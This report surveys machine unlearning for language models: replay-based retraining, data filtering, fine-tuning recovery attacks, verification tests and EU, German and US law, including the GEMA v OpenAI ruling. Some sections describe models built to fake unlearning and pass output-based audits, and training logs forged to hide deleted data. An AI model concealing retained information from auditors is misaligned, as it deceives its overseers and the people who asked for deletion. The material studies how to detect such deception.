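X's design keeps a single model and makes its training repeatable. The system processes the text in small batches and logs 32 bytes for each one: a fingerprint of the documents and their order, the random seed, the size of the adjustment and a few counters. The log contains no text, and for 800,000 batches it would take up only 25.6 megabytes. The operator also saves checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights and of the training software's internal state.

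To delete a document, the operator loads a checkpoint from before the model first trained on it, then repeats the rest of the run without it. It can't simply subtract the document's contribution, because each step depends on the one before. In simplified form,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \text{Update}\Big(\theta_t,\ \sum_i g(\theta_t; B_i)\Big),$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$ and $g(\theta_t; B_i)$ for the change that batch $B_i$ calls for. Leaving out the document alters $\theta_{t+1}$, and with it every later value of $g$. If nothing else varies, the replay ends with exactly the weights that a run without the document would have produced, down to the last bit.

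A replay can be slow, so the system tries cheaper routes first.

| Route | When the system uses it | What the operator needs from earlier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an adapter | The data trained only a removable adapter, with the main weights frozen | A separate adapter for that group of data | Exact |
| Undo recent steps | The data entered training only in the last few steps | A record of each recent change to the weights | Exact |
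| Approximate update | The request is urgent | Estimates of how sensitive the model is to each weight | Approximate |
| Replay | In all other cases, or after a failed test | Checkpoints, the log and the remaining data | Exact |

The approximate update works much like gradient ascent, but scales the change to each weight by the sensitivity estimates. The system then briefly trains the model on the retain set. Finally, it tests whether it can extract the deleted text or detect that the model trained on that text, and starts a replay if any test fails.

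This is a sensible way to organise an interim measure, but the system's rules require a replay only after a failed test. A model that passes could stay in service indefinitely, even though X calls the approximate model temporary. Many models have passed such tests while still holding the information. A fixed date for the replay would close this loophole.

The evidence for the design is still limited. The 2025 version reports tests on a toy model similar to GPT-2, with 2,009 invented samples. In one run, the checkpoint was saved too late, after the model had trained on some of the data to be deleted, and the weights did not match those of a retrained model. They matched exactly in a controlled run, but the replay covered only two training steps. The storage figures for larger models are estimates. A model with 13 billion weights would need about 130 gigabytes per checkpoint, plus 26 gigabytes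 for each recent step the operator may want to undo.

A later revision of the paper reports exact matches for models with 160 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion weights. Each test ran on one graphics processor and repeated some further training of an existing model, not its original training. Large models are trained on thousands of processors, where adding numbers in a different order can change the rounding and therefore the weights. X has not shown an exact replay under those conditions.

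The revision also acknowledges that scattered documents can force the operator to repeat nearly the whole run. If $k$ documents appear at random points, the first comes up on average $1/(k+1)$ of the way through. That is halfway for one document but only 0.7% for 147, so the operator can skip almost none of the run. The system also cannot help with a model that was trained without the log.

### What fine-tuning brings back

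Fine-tuning quickly undoes most approximate unlearning, so it is a natural test for models that never trained on the material. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of biology papers like those they had filtered out. The models resisted learning the material for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best protections added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't give the models the filtered knowledge.

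Circuit breaking, the main alternative to filtering, did better on some tests. It trains an add-on to scramble a model's activations when the model processes hazardous text. It suppressed answers to multiple-choice questions more than filtering did, and held up better when the researchers put 16 worked examples in the prompt. It also stopped models from using a hazardous passage in the prompt, while filtered models could read the passage and answer correctly. But fine-tuning on Wikipedia soon undid circuit breaking. Using both methods together gave the best protection overall, though no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage that contained the answer.

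The ten thousand steps of fine-tuning also took only about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing time. Their biology papers came from a benchmark project that cost over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to collect.

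In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen filtering by suppressing the unwanted subject throughout training. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed the fifth of the text with the most medical content. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. Gradient ascent tends to severely damage a finished model, but here the ordinary training between these steps kept the general damage small.

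They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many millions of tokens that took.

| Treatment | Model with 113 million weights | Model with 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 2.09 |

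Filtering documents was the weakest treatment at every model size, slightly behind the same filtering followed by RMU. Fine-tuning eventually undid every treatment. In the largest model, DETER multiplied the amount of fine-tuning text needed by 20, to 2.09 million tokens, but that is only 0.01% of what the model had trained on.

Filtering failed after 100,000 tokens of further training here but withstood 300 million in the biology experiment, though the tests measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specialised facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose. A model can probably get better at that by picking up the style and vocabulary. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also much smaller and had trained on far less text. Both studies still suggest that keeping material out of training makes it harder to add later, but not impossible,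 because anyone who has the material can train the model on it.

### How a clean model can still give the answer

A model retrained without a text may still reproduce it by assembling it from near-copies, quotations and stock phrases that remain in the training data. Jha and colleagues cite experiments in which models completed passages word for word after researchers had removed all exact matches from the training data.

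Models can also infer facts that were left out of their training data. On four-option biology questions, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored 34% to 35%, compared with 43% for the unfiltered model and 25% for guessing. These scores exclude questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which the researchers dropped because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test. The filtered models' remaining advantage over guessing could come from hazardous documents the filter missed, from ordinary biology or from subtler clues in the wording.

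Statements the model invented are even harder to remove by retraining. As with the story about Holmen, the training data may contain no false document to delete, and deleting true ones can make the model more likely to guess. Someone who objects to an answer may therefore still need a filter, or a correction that the system retrieves when it answers, after the retraining.

### Changing one's mind, and copies that cannot come back

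As with approximate unlearning, an operator can reverse the removal immediately only if it has kept the old weights, which still contain the information. Otherwise it has to put the documents back in the training data and wait for another training run. Access to dangerous knowledge can be restored more quickly, because filtered models can use information in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could let trusted users connect the model to a database of the missing material. The provider could withdraw that access at any time.

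X's replay system makes it harder to destroy old versions because it needs checkpoints, some of which may still be influenced by deleted documents. The revised paper shows that the deleted text is gone from the store that the replay reads, but does not show this for backups, caches or old checkpoints. X also did not test how to retire checkpoints over a series of deletion requests.

Retraining does not change copies of the weights that other people have already downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues begin their paper by quoting a warning from the *International AI Safety Report* that nobody can roll back all the existing copies of a public model. A developer can publish a retrained version and ask people to switch, but anyone who wants the deleted material has a reason to keep the old one. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to remove dangerous material before the first release.

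## How can anyone check that the information is gone?

Testing cannot prove that a system is unable to produce the information, because it covers only the questions and methods that someone tried, but a single leaked answer proves that the system still can. How much evidence a provider needs depends on what it claims to have done.

### Three claims

| What the provider claims | Evidence it needs | Who can gather that evidence |
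|---|---|---|
| The system no longer says it | Ordinary questions to the live product, repeated many times, through every route, and again after updates | Partly, anyone with an account |
| The model cannot readily be made to say it | Determined attempts at recovery, with the testers' access and effort stated | The provider, or an auditor with the weights |
| The data had no influence on the model | Records of how the provider made the model and from what data | The provider, or an auditor who can inspect its training |

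The first and third claims are independent. A filter can make the first true without changing the model, and users may still get the answer from a retrained model.

Xu and colleagues want the provider to set the pass marks for any of these claims before testing starts. The provider should state how much of the information may remain, how well the model must still do other tasks, and how far unrelated answers may change. A provider that sets the marks afterwards can choose ones that its results already meet.

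### "No influence" as a formula

The formal standard for removal puts numbers on the comparison with retrained models that Yoon and colleagues describe. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the full training data, $F$ the forget set and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Then $U$ meets the standard for given values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, F) \in S] \;\leq\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in S] + \delta,$$

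and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. $S$ can stand for any property an investigator might look for, such as completing a certain phone number. Suppose 10% of retrained models would complete it. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, between 9.0% and 11.1% of treated models may do so. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the factor $e^\varepsilon$ is 148 and the upper limit is no limit at all. When both numbers are zero, the unlearning is exact.

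The formula comes from differential privacy, a training method that limits each example's contribution and adds noise to hide it. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) explains why such guarantees rarely apply to large models. Many of the proofs cover only problems with a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks don't have. Private training needs a lot of memory and often makes the model less accurate. The guarantee also weakens with each deletion. It loosens at best with the square root of the number of requests, so it is at least ten times looser after 100 requests. Nobody has settled which value of $\varepsilon$ is good enough.

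In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) add that developers must build these methods into training from the start. The methods therefore can't be applied to a model already in use. A complaint about a fact may not define $F$, since nobody knows which documents taught the model that fact.

Researchers can estimate $\varepsilon$ for small models. In a 2023 competition that Liu describes, entrants had to make an image model forget some of its training photographs of faces. The organisers compared 512 models from each entry with 512 retrained models and measured how well an attacker could tell them apart. Retrained models scored about 0.19, the winning entry 0.12 and simple gradient ascent 0.06. These scores cover only one attacker, so they are not a proof. The test would also be impractical for a language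 model. At five days per run, as in O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiment, 512 runs would take seven years on the same cluster.

In *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, an expert report for the European Data Protection Board, Shrishak questions whether a treated model should have to match a retrained one, since retrained models differ from one another by chance. This is a good objection to comparing a treated model with a single retrained one. The formula avoids the problem by comparing probabilities over all possible runs, but that is also why it is so hard to check.

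### Tests in place of a proof

Without a proof, a provider has to rely on tests. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | Access it requires | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded and translated questions | The product | Wordings, formats and languages that nobody tried |
| Repeated sampling | The product, and many queries | Rare leaks, and other kinds of question |
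| Membership inference | The model's probabilities | Data that the test could not detect in the original model either |
| Inspection of activations | The weights | Whether an untried attack would recover the information |
| Relearning, compared with a model that never saw the data | The weights and a reference model | Longer training, or training on other data |

### Reworded questions

Most research on unlearning relies on a fixed set of questions. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that 82% of the 72 papers from 2024 that they reviewed used one set of questions about what the model should forget and a separate set about what it should keep. They then made small, harmless changes to popular benchmarks to test whether the results stayed the same.

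One modified version of the TOFU benchmark put two questions in the same prompt, one about an author the model should forget and one about an author it should remember. A retrained model made up a description of the forgotten author and named the other correctly. A model trained to decline questions about the forgotten author refused to answer either question. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions, named both authors, including the one it should have hidden.

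Another change replaced a wrong option in harmless multiple-choice questions with "SARS-CoV-2". The untreated model generally did slightly better than before, but the accuracy of a model treated with RMU, the method that scrambles activations, fell by 28%.

Methods can also fit the test too closely. ECO's classifier separated hazardous questions from harmless ones perfectly, but it relied on a heading that the testing software added to every question. The headings of harmless questions often included the word "college". Without the headings, the classifier was right 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

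Thaker, Hu and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks are limited measures of progress at best and misleading at worst. The evidence supports this, because their changes were so mild that an ordinary user might make them by accident, but it doesn't show that every method fails. A provider should have someone who hasn't seen the development questions write the test, in several formats and in every language the product supports. Pan and Wang's comparison showed that a classifier can do very badly outside English.

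### Asking the same question many times

Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Most benchmarks remove this randomness by always taking the most likely token. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan et al., 2025) shows that this can hide information a model still produces under random sampling. The researchers asked models about a news article on a Polish bus route to Hel that had changed its number from 666. When the most likely token was always taken, a model treated with negative preference optimisation produced irrelevant text about debris. At least one of 64 random samples gave the new number, 669. Once a model happens to pick the first token of a suppressed answer, the rest often follows with high probability.

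Their measure, for a test that counts each answer as either a leak or not, is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers leaks. If a tester collects $n$ answers and $c$ of them leak, the estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With two leaks in 200 answers, the leak rate is only 1%, but a user who asks 64 times has a 54% chance of seeing one.

A model retrained without the article also gave the number 669 in one of its 64 samples. It may have guessed, since the question mentions the old number, 666, which is close to 669. If the test counted every correct answer as a failure, even proper removal would fail it. The tester therefore needs to know how often a model without the data gives the same answer.

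### What 3,000 clean answers mean

Scholten and colleagues show how to turn a count of leaks into a bound on the leak rate. The simplest case is a test with no leaks. If each answer leaks with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ clean answers in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

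If a model gives 3,000 test answers without a leak, the provider can be 95% confident that the leak rate is no higher than about 0.1%. A popular chatbot may get a million similar questions, and a rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 leaks. The true rate could be much lower, or zero. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the provider would need about three million answers without a leak.

The calculation assumes that the 3,000 answers are independent and that later questions come from the same mix. Scholten and colleagues draw all the answers for a bound from a single prompt. A provider can instead cover a range of questions by picking them at random from real traffic, but then the bound applies only to similar traffic. Suppose the whole test was in English, and the system leaks every time someone asks in Portuguese. The test finds no leaks, but if 1% of the next million questions are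 in Portuguese, the system leaks 10,000 times.

Repeating a few questions doesn't solve this. A test with 30 questions and 100 answers to each also produces 3,000 answers, but only 100 for any one question, which gives a bound of about 3% for that question. People trying to extract information will also choose questions that a random sample of ordinary traffic is unlikely to include. All these figures depend on recognising a leak, and a program that looks for exact words will miss a home address described as "the blue house opposite the station".

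### Was this text in the training data?

Membership inference estimates whether a model was trained on a given text, usually by checking whether the model assigns the text an unusually high probability. After unlearning, a tester compares the deleted texts with similar ones that the model was not trained on. Developers often consider the unlearning successful if the test can't distinguish the two groups better than chance.

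Shrishak considers membership inference an unreliable test of deletion, because a well-built model may resist it even when the data is in the model. The tester should first run the same test on the original model. If the test did no better than chance there too, a chance-level result after the treatment is not evidence of deletion.

The treatment can also make a passage stand out by making it far less probable under the model than ordinary text. An outsider may then conclude that someone asked the provider to delete it. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven unlearning methods on TOFU for signs like this. Four methods hid the deletion well, three did so partly and four failed. An outsider who can question the model both before and after the treatment has an even better chance of working out what changed.

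### Looking inside the model

Peleg and colleagues tried to detect hidden knowledge from activations alone, without getting the model to answer anything. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, they pair each question $q_i$ about a subject with a copy $a_i$ that has the identifying names replaced. Subtracting the activations cancels most of what the two questions have in common:

$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i) - h(a_i).$$

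They expect these differences to point in roughly the same direction from one question to the next if the model knows the subject, and to scatter if it doesn't. To measure the scatter, they split the questions into ten groups, average the direction within each group, and compare the averages. One of their scores is zero when all ten directions agree and about 2 when the directions are unrelated.

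They first compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about TOFU's invented authors. All the models had information about Harry Potter, but none had any about the invented authors. The best measures separated the two subjects in all ten models tested, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The average gap on the score just described was 1.2.

They then applied five unlearning methods to three models with seven or eight billion weights, for three subjects: Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare. They used four attacks to try to recover the information or detect its traces. For each attack, the table shows the strongest correlation between its success and a measure of scatter, across 44 or 45 treated models. The measures differ from row to row.

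| Attack | Correlation between scatter and success |
|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | −0.51 |
| Text optimised to provoke an answer | +0.45 |
| Activation steering | +0.48 |
| Membership inference | No reliable correlation |

More scatter went with less recovery through worked examples but with more recovery through steering and optimised text. Peleg and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that worked examples need one coherent direction to revive, while the other two attacks benefit from having several. For now, an auditor can't treat high scatter as a sign of safety without specifying the attack. The result for worked examples is also tentative, because that attack recovered almost nothing on average from any of the models.

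One case still gives reason to distrust tests that look only at answers. After gradient ascent, a Llama 3 model's replies about the subject it was supposed to forget shared no words with the correct answers, yet some of its scatter measures were almost the same as the original model's.

The study had no model trained from scratch without Harry Potter, so it used invented authors as examples of subjects the model has no information about. But a famous wizard and an invented author also differ in other ways. Replacing names can also change how the software splits a question into tokens, which may affect the activations. The method needs little enough compute to help an auditor decide which models to attack first, but it is too indirect to certify that information is gone.

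### Relearning with a fair comparison

A relearning test involves briefly fine-tuning the treated model and measuring how fast the information returns. To interpret the result, a provider needs a reference, ideally a model that was never trained on the data and gets the same fine-tuning.

Suppose the reference model needs 400 training steps to answer half the questions correctly (these numbers are invented). A treated model that also needs about 400 passes. One that needs 30 probably still held most of the information. The questions should cover facts that the fine-tuning text leaves out, as in Deeb and Roger's design.

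Xu and colleagues apply the same rule to compression. A tester who rounds the treated model's weights should round the reference model's weights in the same way. They also recommend trying to extract strings that the model never learned, to catch attacks that supply the answer themselves. Each attack should start from a fresh copy of the model, so that one test doesn't affect the next.

Most providers have no reference model for a particular complaint. A rougher substitute is to compare how quickly the treated model relearns the complainant's details with how quickly it learns similar facts about invented people. If it learns the complainant's details much faster, some trace of them probably remains. A small difference would be weak evidence, because real people differ from invented ones in other ways too.

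### Checking the rest of the system

Even a perfect test of the model leaves out the search index, caches, saved memories and other copies. Xu and colleagues propose listing every route by which the information could reach a user, then recording whether each one passed, failed or went untested. If there are $N$ routes and all count equally, two figures summarise the result:

$$\text{tested} = \frac{\text{routes tested}}{N}, \qquad \text{passed} = \frac{\text{routes passed}}{N}.$$

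If a provider lists ten routes, tests eight and passes seven, it would report that it tested 80% of the routes and passed 70%. Reporting only that seven of eight tests succeeded would hide the two untested routes. A provider could easily raise both percentages by splitting one safe route into five, and neither percentage shows whether the list of routes is complete.

The checks should include inspecting the index and caches directly and questioning the complete system. A letter from a search supplier or business customer saying that it has deleted its copy does not verify the deletion.

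The provider has to repeat the checks after anything that could bring the information back, such as a rebuilt index, a restored backup, further fine-tuning or a reconnected copy of the database. Copilot's false stories about Martin Bernklau disappeared for three days and then came back, so a test on the second day would have passed.

### Why the weights can't prove deletion

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that different datasets can produce the same model, so even full access to the weights doesn't reveal the training data. In Liu's example, the straight line fitted to the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) is $y = 2x$, with or without the middle point. Someone who sees only the line can't tell whether that point was in the data.

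Neural networks train on small batches of examples, and each step depends on the average adjustment computed from a batch. Many different batches give nearly the same average. Thudi and colleagues prove that, with large enough batches, a provider can account for a model's training using data that excludes a given record, to within any tolerance above zero. The weights alone therefore can't show whether the record was used.

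The argument also applies to training logs. A log that lists the data and saves the weights at intervals lets an auditor repeat a few steps and compare the results. But a provider that already has the real log could replace the entries for a deleted record without changing the weights. Thudi and colleagues tested this with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the substituted steps differed from the real ones by only about 0.000001.

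They conclude that a provider can credibly claim only to have followed a particular procedure, and that an outsider has to check that it did. Their experiment used a very small model, and they acknowledge that stricter checks might catch the substitution, so it doesn't show that every log is easy to fake. The proof also needs some tolerance for rounding. A replay that reproduces the weights exactly would not allow any, but researchers have so far shown such replays only on a small scale.

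### Passing the tests without removing anything

A dishonest provider may not need to forge a log if the auditor checks only the model's outputs. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built image classifiers whose outputs imitated unlearning while their internal representations stayed the same. These classifiers passed output-based checks about 97% of the time.

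The proposed remedy compares activations in the original and treated models, both for the deleted images and for similar images that the model should keep. To count, a change has to appear in at least two of four measurements and be larger than chance would explain. The method was correct in about 99% of cases when the deletion request covered a whole category of images and in 95% when it covered individual images. It rejected more than 99% of the deceptive models.

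The auditor needs both models, along with software that reports their activations faithfully. The method doesn't show that the provider's customers are using the model the auditor examined. Detecting a change also doesn't prove removal, since methods like RMU change activations but leave the knowledge recoverable.

Tiwary and colleagues propose a different kind of evidence, which the provider calculates itself. For each text, it measures how much less probable the text has become:

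$$G = \text{average over tokens of } \big[\log p_{\text{original}} - \log p_{\text{treated}}\big].$$

A large gap for the deleted data and a small one for everything else would indicate that the provider acted on the request. None of the eleven methods tested met this requirement while also forgetting the data, keeping other knowledge and hiding the deletion from outsiders.

Where the gap was missing, they added training to widen it directly, aiming for an average of 6, which makes each deleted token about 400 times less probable. But in their design, the live system drafts its answers with the original model, uses the gap to reject drafts that contain the deleted material, and tries again. This can work well as suppression, but users still get answers from the original weights. An auditor who saw only the gap could mistake the suppression for removal.

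### Logs, cryptographic proofs and auditors

A provider can make its training log harder to alter by giving an outsider a fingerprint of it. Thudi and colleagues point out that this isn't enough, because the provider could present an altered log as the record of a new training run. They see more promise in verifiable computing, which produces evidence that a computer carried out a particular calculation on particular data.

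Zero-knowledge proofs can provide such evidence without revealing the provider's data or weights. *zkUnlearner* (2025) presents a framework for these proofs that is designed to resist forged unlearning, and *ZK-APEX* (2025) applies the idea to approximate unlearning in personalised models. A proof can establish that the provider ran the stated procedure on the stated data, but not that the provider found every copy of a song or an address before starting. A proof of approximate unlearning can also be valid even if the procedure only hid the information.

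An outside auditor can check some of what the mathematics doesn't cover. For a retrained model, the auditor can search the training data for the deleted material and its near-copies, confirm that training began from random weights, and match a fingerprint of the finished weights to the model in the live service. Liu says of exact methods, such as training on separate shards, that "the algorithm is the proof". That holds only if the provider ran the algorithm, so the auditor still has to check the records and question the people who keep them.

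Suppression is easier to audit than removal. If the goal is only to stop the system from giving certain answers, the auditor can test that directly, without knowing what the weights contain.

### What a complainant can check

Someone with only an ordinary account can check whether the product still gives the answer. It is best to start a new chat each time, with saved memory turned off, because earlier questions can affect the answer. This may have happened when Holmen looked up his brother before himself. The question should be a plain one, such as "Who is…?", and shouldn't include the false claim or private detail, because the chatbot may repeat it.

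If a model answers the same question 60 times without revealing the information, the leak rate for that question is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. The complainant can also try nicknames, other languages and, where the product allows it, web search both on and off. A friend with a developer account can try the API, which may lack the consumer app's filters. The complainant should save the full replies with their dates and the model's name, then repeat the test a few weeks later and after each new release.

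A useful control is to ask the same question about an invented person with a similar name and home town. If the chatbot makes up a crime for that person too, its answer about the real person is probably also a guess, and deleting documents may not help. An error message or a fixed refusal suggests a filter. A vague answer could come from a filter, a change to the weights or a model that never learned the information.

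The complainant can also write to the provider and ask which of the three claims it is making. If the provider says the information is gone from the model, the complainant can ask whether it changed the weights, which versions it changed, what tests it ran and what it compared the results with. A provider that has only added a name to a list will find those questions hard to answer. Even a detailed reply isn't proof, because the complainant can't confirm from outside that the data had no influence on the model.

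## What do regulators and courts accept, and how soon?

Regulators and courts usually accept suppression as a first response to a complaint. For false statements and intimate images, the law rarely requires more. European data protection law can later require removal if the cost is proportionate. Two German copyright rulings, neither final, go further and treat a work memorised in the weights as an unlawful copy in itself.

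| Area of law | Due fast | Due eventually | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection | An answer within one month, or three for complex requests; a filter if retraining has to wait | Retraining, unless it would be disproportionate | The operator shows that its filter works and is hard to get around |
| German copyright | An end to the copying, with no grace period | A model without the work, or a licence | The owner shows that simple prompts bring out recognisable text |
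| US copyright | No fixed deadline; in one case, guardrails that the parties agreed on | Depends on whether the training was fair use | Evidence of what users can get the system to reproduce |
| German law on false statements | An end to the statement once a court orders it | Keeping the statement from coming back | A record of the false answer |
| US defamation | No fixed deadline, but ignoring a complaint is risky | Damages, if the claimant wins | Falsehood, fault and usually harm |
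| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Removal of an intimate image within 48 hours | Reasonable efforts to remove identical copies | A signed request that identifies the image |

### A month to answer

Under the GDPR, people can have inaccurate data about them corrected and, in certain cases, have data erased. If they object to an operator's use of their data, the operator must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. They can also ask for restriction, which lets the operator store the data but not otherwise use it while checking a disputed fact or considering an objection.

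The GDPR's closest equivalent to an interim measure is restriction of processing, but an operator can't lock one person's data in a model because the model has no separate entry for each person. A filter can hide what the model writes about someone, but it doesn't stop the use of any information about them in the model's weights.

Under the GDPR, an operator must answer a request within a month. It can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous, provided it tells the person about the extension within the first month. The answer may be a refusal with reasons. In the Munich copyright case described below, OpenAI said that training a new model takes six months. That is twice the GDPR's three-month maximum, so retraining can rarely be the first response.

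These limits apply to the company but not to the regulator, and Holmen's complaint was still pending after 20 months. Complainants can take a regulator to court if they hear nothing from it for three months, and they can also sue the company directly.

### When a model holds personal data

People can use these rights over training data that identifies them, but they can use them over the finished model only if the model is not anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of anyone extracting that data from it, or obtaining the data by asking it questions, even by accident, is insignificant. Regulators decide this case by case and have to consider every method that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to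 use. They can order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to erase the dataset or even the model.

Most large chatbots probably fail this test. CNIL considers that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, especially about public figures.

Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view in a discussion paper of July 2024. It argued that a language model stores fragments of words and the relationships between them, which are not personal data. On that view, people have rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but the weights contain no personal data to erase. The EDPB's later opinion still allows a developer to show that a particular model is anonymous, but nobody can assume that all models are.

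An operator that receives a request from someone has to find out what its model holds about them. CNIL accepts that operators generally cannot list everything a model has memorised about a person. They should let the person help, for instance by sending prompts that bring out the data, and CNIL recommends keeping a set of test questions for such requests. If the operator finds memorised data, it should confirm this and provide sample answers. If it finds none but cannot rule out memorisation, it should say that the model may have memorised something.

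If the answer came from a connected document store, the request should go to whoever added the store.

### What CNIL accepts

In its guidance of 5 January 2026, CNIL ranks retraining as the most effective remedy. The operator first corrects or erases the training data, and can handle many requests in one training run. If no run is due within the GDPR's time limit, the operator may use a filter until the next one. After retraining, it should give its customers the new version, if necessary under a contract that allows them to use only up-to-date versions, and encourage anyone with an older copy to delete it.

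A filter can also take the place of retraining if retraining would be disproportionate, either for the time being or permanently. CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm from disclosing it against the computing, environmental, staff and financial costs. It gives two contrasting examples:

- A public figure asks for erasure from a large model that correctly describes public figures' roles. The operator may in principle refuse, because retraining would cost so much.
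- An insurance customer discovers that a model reveals how much an insurer paid on a claim. The operator must in principle offer a solution.

CNIL also mentions people whom a model falsely describes as criminals or dead. Someone in Holmen's position would therefore have a strong case for some remedy, though not necessarily for retraining.

The operator must show that its filter is "sufficiently effective and robust", which CNIL explains to mean that people cannot circumvent it. Taken literally, that would rule out almost any filter, including Pan and Wang's multilingual one, which missed some paraphrased questions. CNIL's guidance does not specify an acceptable failure rate. A workable reading would be that the operator must measure how often the filter fails on plain, reworded and translated questions, and that the acceptable rate depends on the likely harm.

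CNIL prefers filters that use general rules to filters that use a list of names. An operator that uses a list has to keep it secure and assess whether the filter exposes the people on it. The developer should also give companies that build on its model the means to apply the same protection. OpenAI apparently did not do this for ChatGPT's name filter, since the blocked names caused no problems in the API.

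One weakness of the guidance is that a developer that cannot identify the people in its training data does not have to keep the data just to retrain later. Once the data is gone, the developer cannot retrain the model, and a temporary filter may become permanent. CNIL partly compensates by warning that, if unlearning techniques improve, operators may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

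### Is filtering erasure?

Regulators and their advisers disagree about whether a filter counts as erasure. CNIL treats it as an alternative to erasure that deals with some of a model's effects "without deleting data from the model itself". The joint conference of German data protection authorities similarly said in its AI guidance of May 2024 that filtering a model's output does not generally amount to erasure under the GDPR, because the data may still be available to the model. It added that a filter can help protect the people concerned.

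Shrishak's expert report for the EDPB, which does not necessarily reflect the board's position, is stricter. It defines erasure as deleting both the training data and its influence on the model, and correction as doing the same and then adding the correct data. Retraining achieves this, while output controls are easy to circumvent, especially for someone who has the weights. The report describes a compromise for developers that cannot retrain after every request. They train the model with a method that limits each record's influence, delete records as requests arrive, and replace the model once enough requests have built up.

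The Hamburg paper leads to the most lenient result. If the weights hold no personal data, the operator only has to deal with inputs and outputs.

The disagreement affects what an operator may tell the complainant more than what it does in the first few weeks, when a filter is usually all it can manage. CNIL wants operators to explain whether their response covers the training data or the model, particularly if a change to the data has not yet reached the model. Under both CNIL's and the German conference's readings, a company that adds a filter and writes "we have erased your data" would be misleading the complainant.

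### Song lyrics in the weights

GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Its lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, with web search switched off. ChatGPT replied with recognisable lyrics, some of them altered. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court, or Landgericht (LG) München I, largely ruled in GEMA's favour.

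In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) treated lyrics memorised by OpenAI's model as copies under German copyright law. OpenAI had argued that nobody could point to a distinct set of data in the model that contained the lyrics. The court considered this irrelevant and compared the weights to an MP3 file, which also stores a work in a different form. EU law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court applied this exception only to assembling the training data, not to copies that remain in the model.

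The court ordered OpenAI to stop copying the lyrics in its models and, separately, to stop reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers. It also said that a copy exists even if extracting it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. An output filter would therefore address only the answers and leave the copy in the weights. Approximate unlearning that leaves the text recoverable would probably not remove the copy either. These are inferences from the court's reasoning, since the orders do not mention either remedy.

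The court noted that OpenAI could take a licence, which would make the copies lawful without removing them. *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, suggests combining filters now with licences or retraining for future versions.

The court refused OpenAI's request for six months to comply. GEMA had sent a warning letter on 6 November 2024, and by OpenAI's estimate the company could have trained a new model in the year that followed. By this reasoning, an operator should start planning a replacement when the first credible complaint arrives rather than wait for a judgment.

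Fixing the problem may not be enough either. Under German law, a past infringement creates a presumption that it will happen again. The court said that only a binding promise backed by a penalty removes that presumption, and OpenAI had not given one. OpenAI had already removed GPT-4, one of the two models in the case, from ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025, but the court still included it in the order.

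GEMA needed little technical evidence. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics, and the court compared the lyrics with the model's answers. Short extracts were enough to infringe, including 15 words of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad". A filter that blocks only long quotations would miss both.

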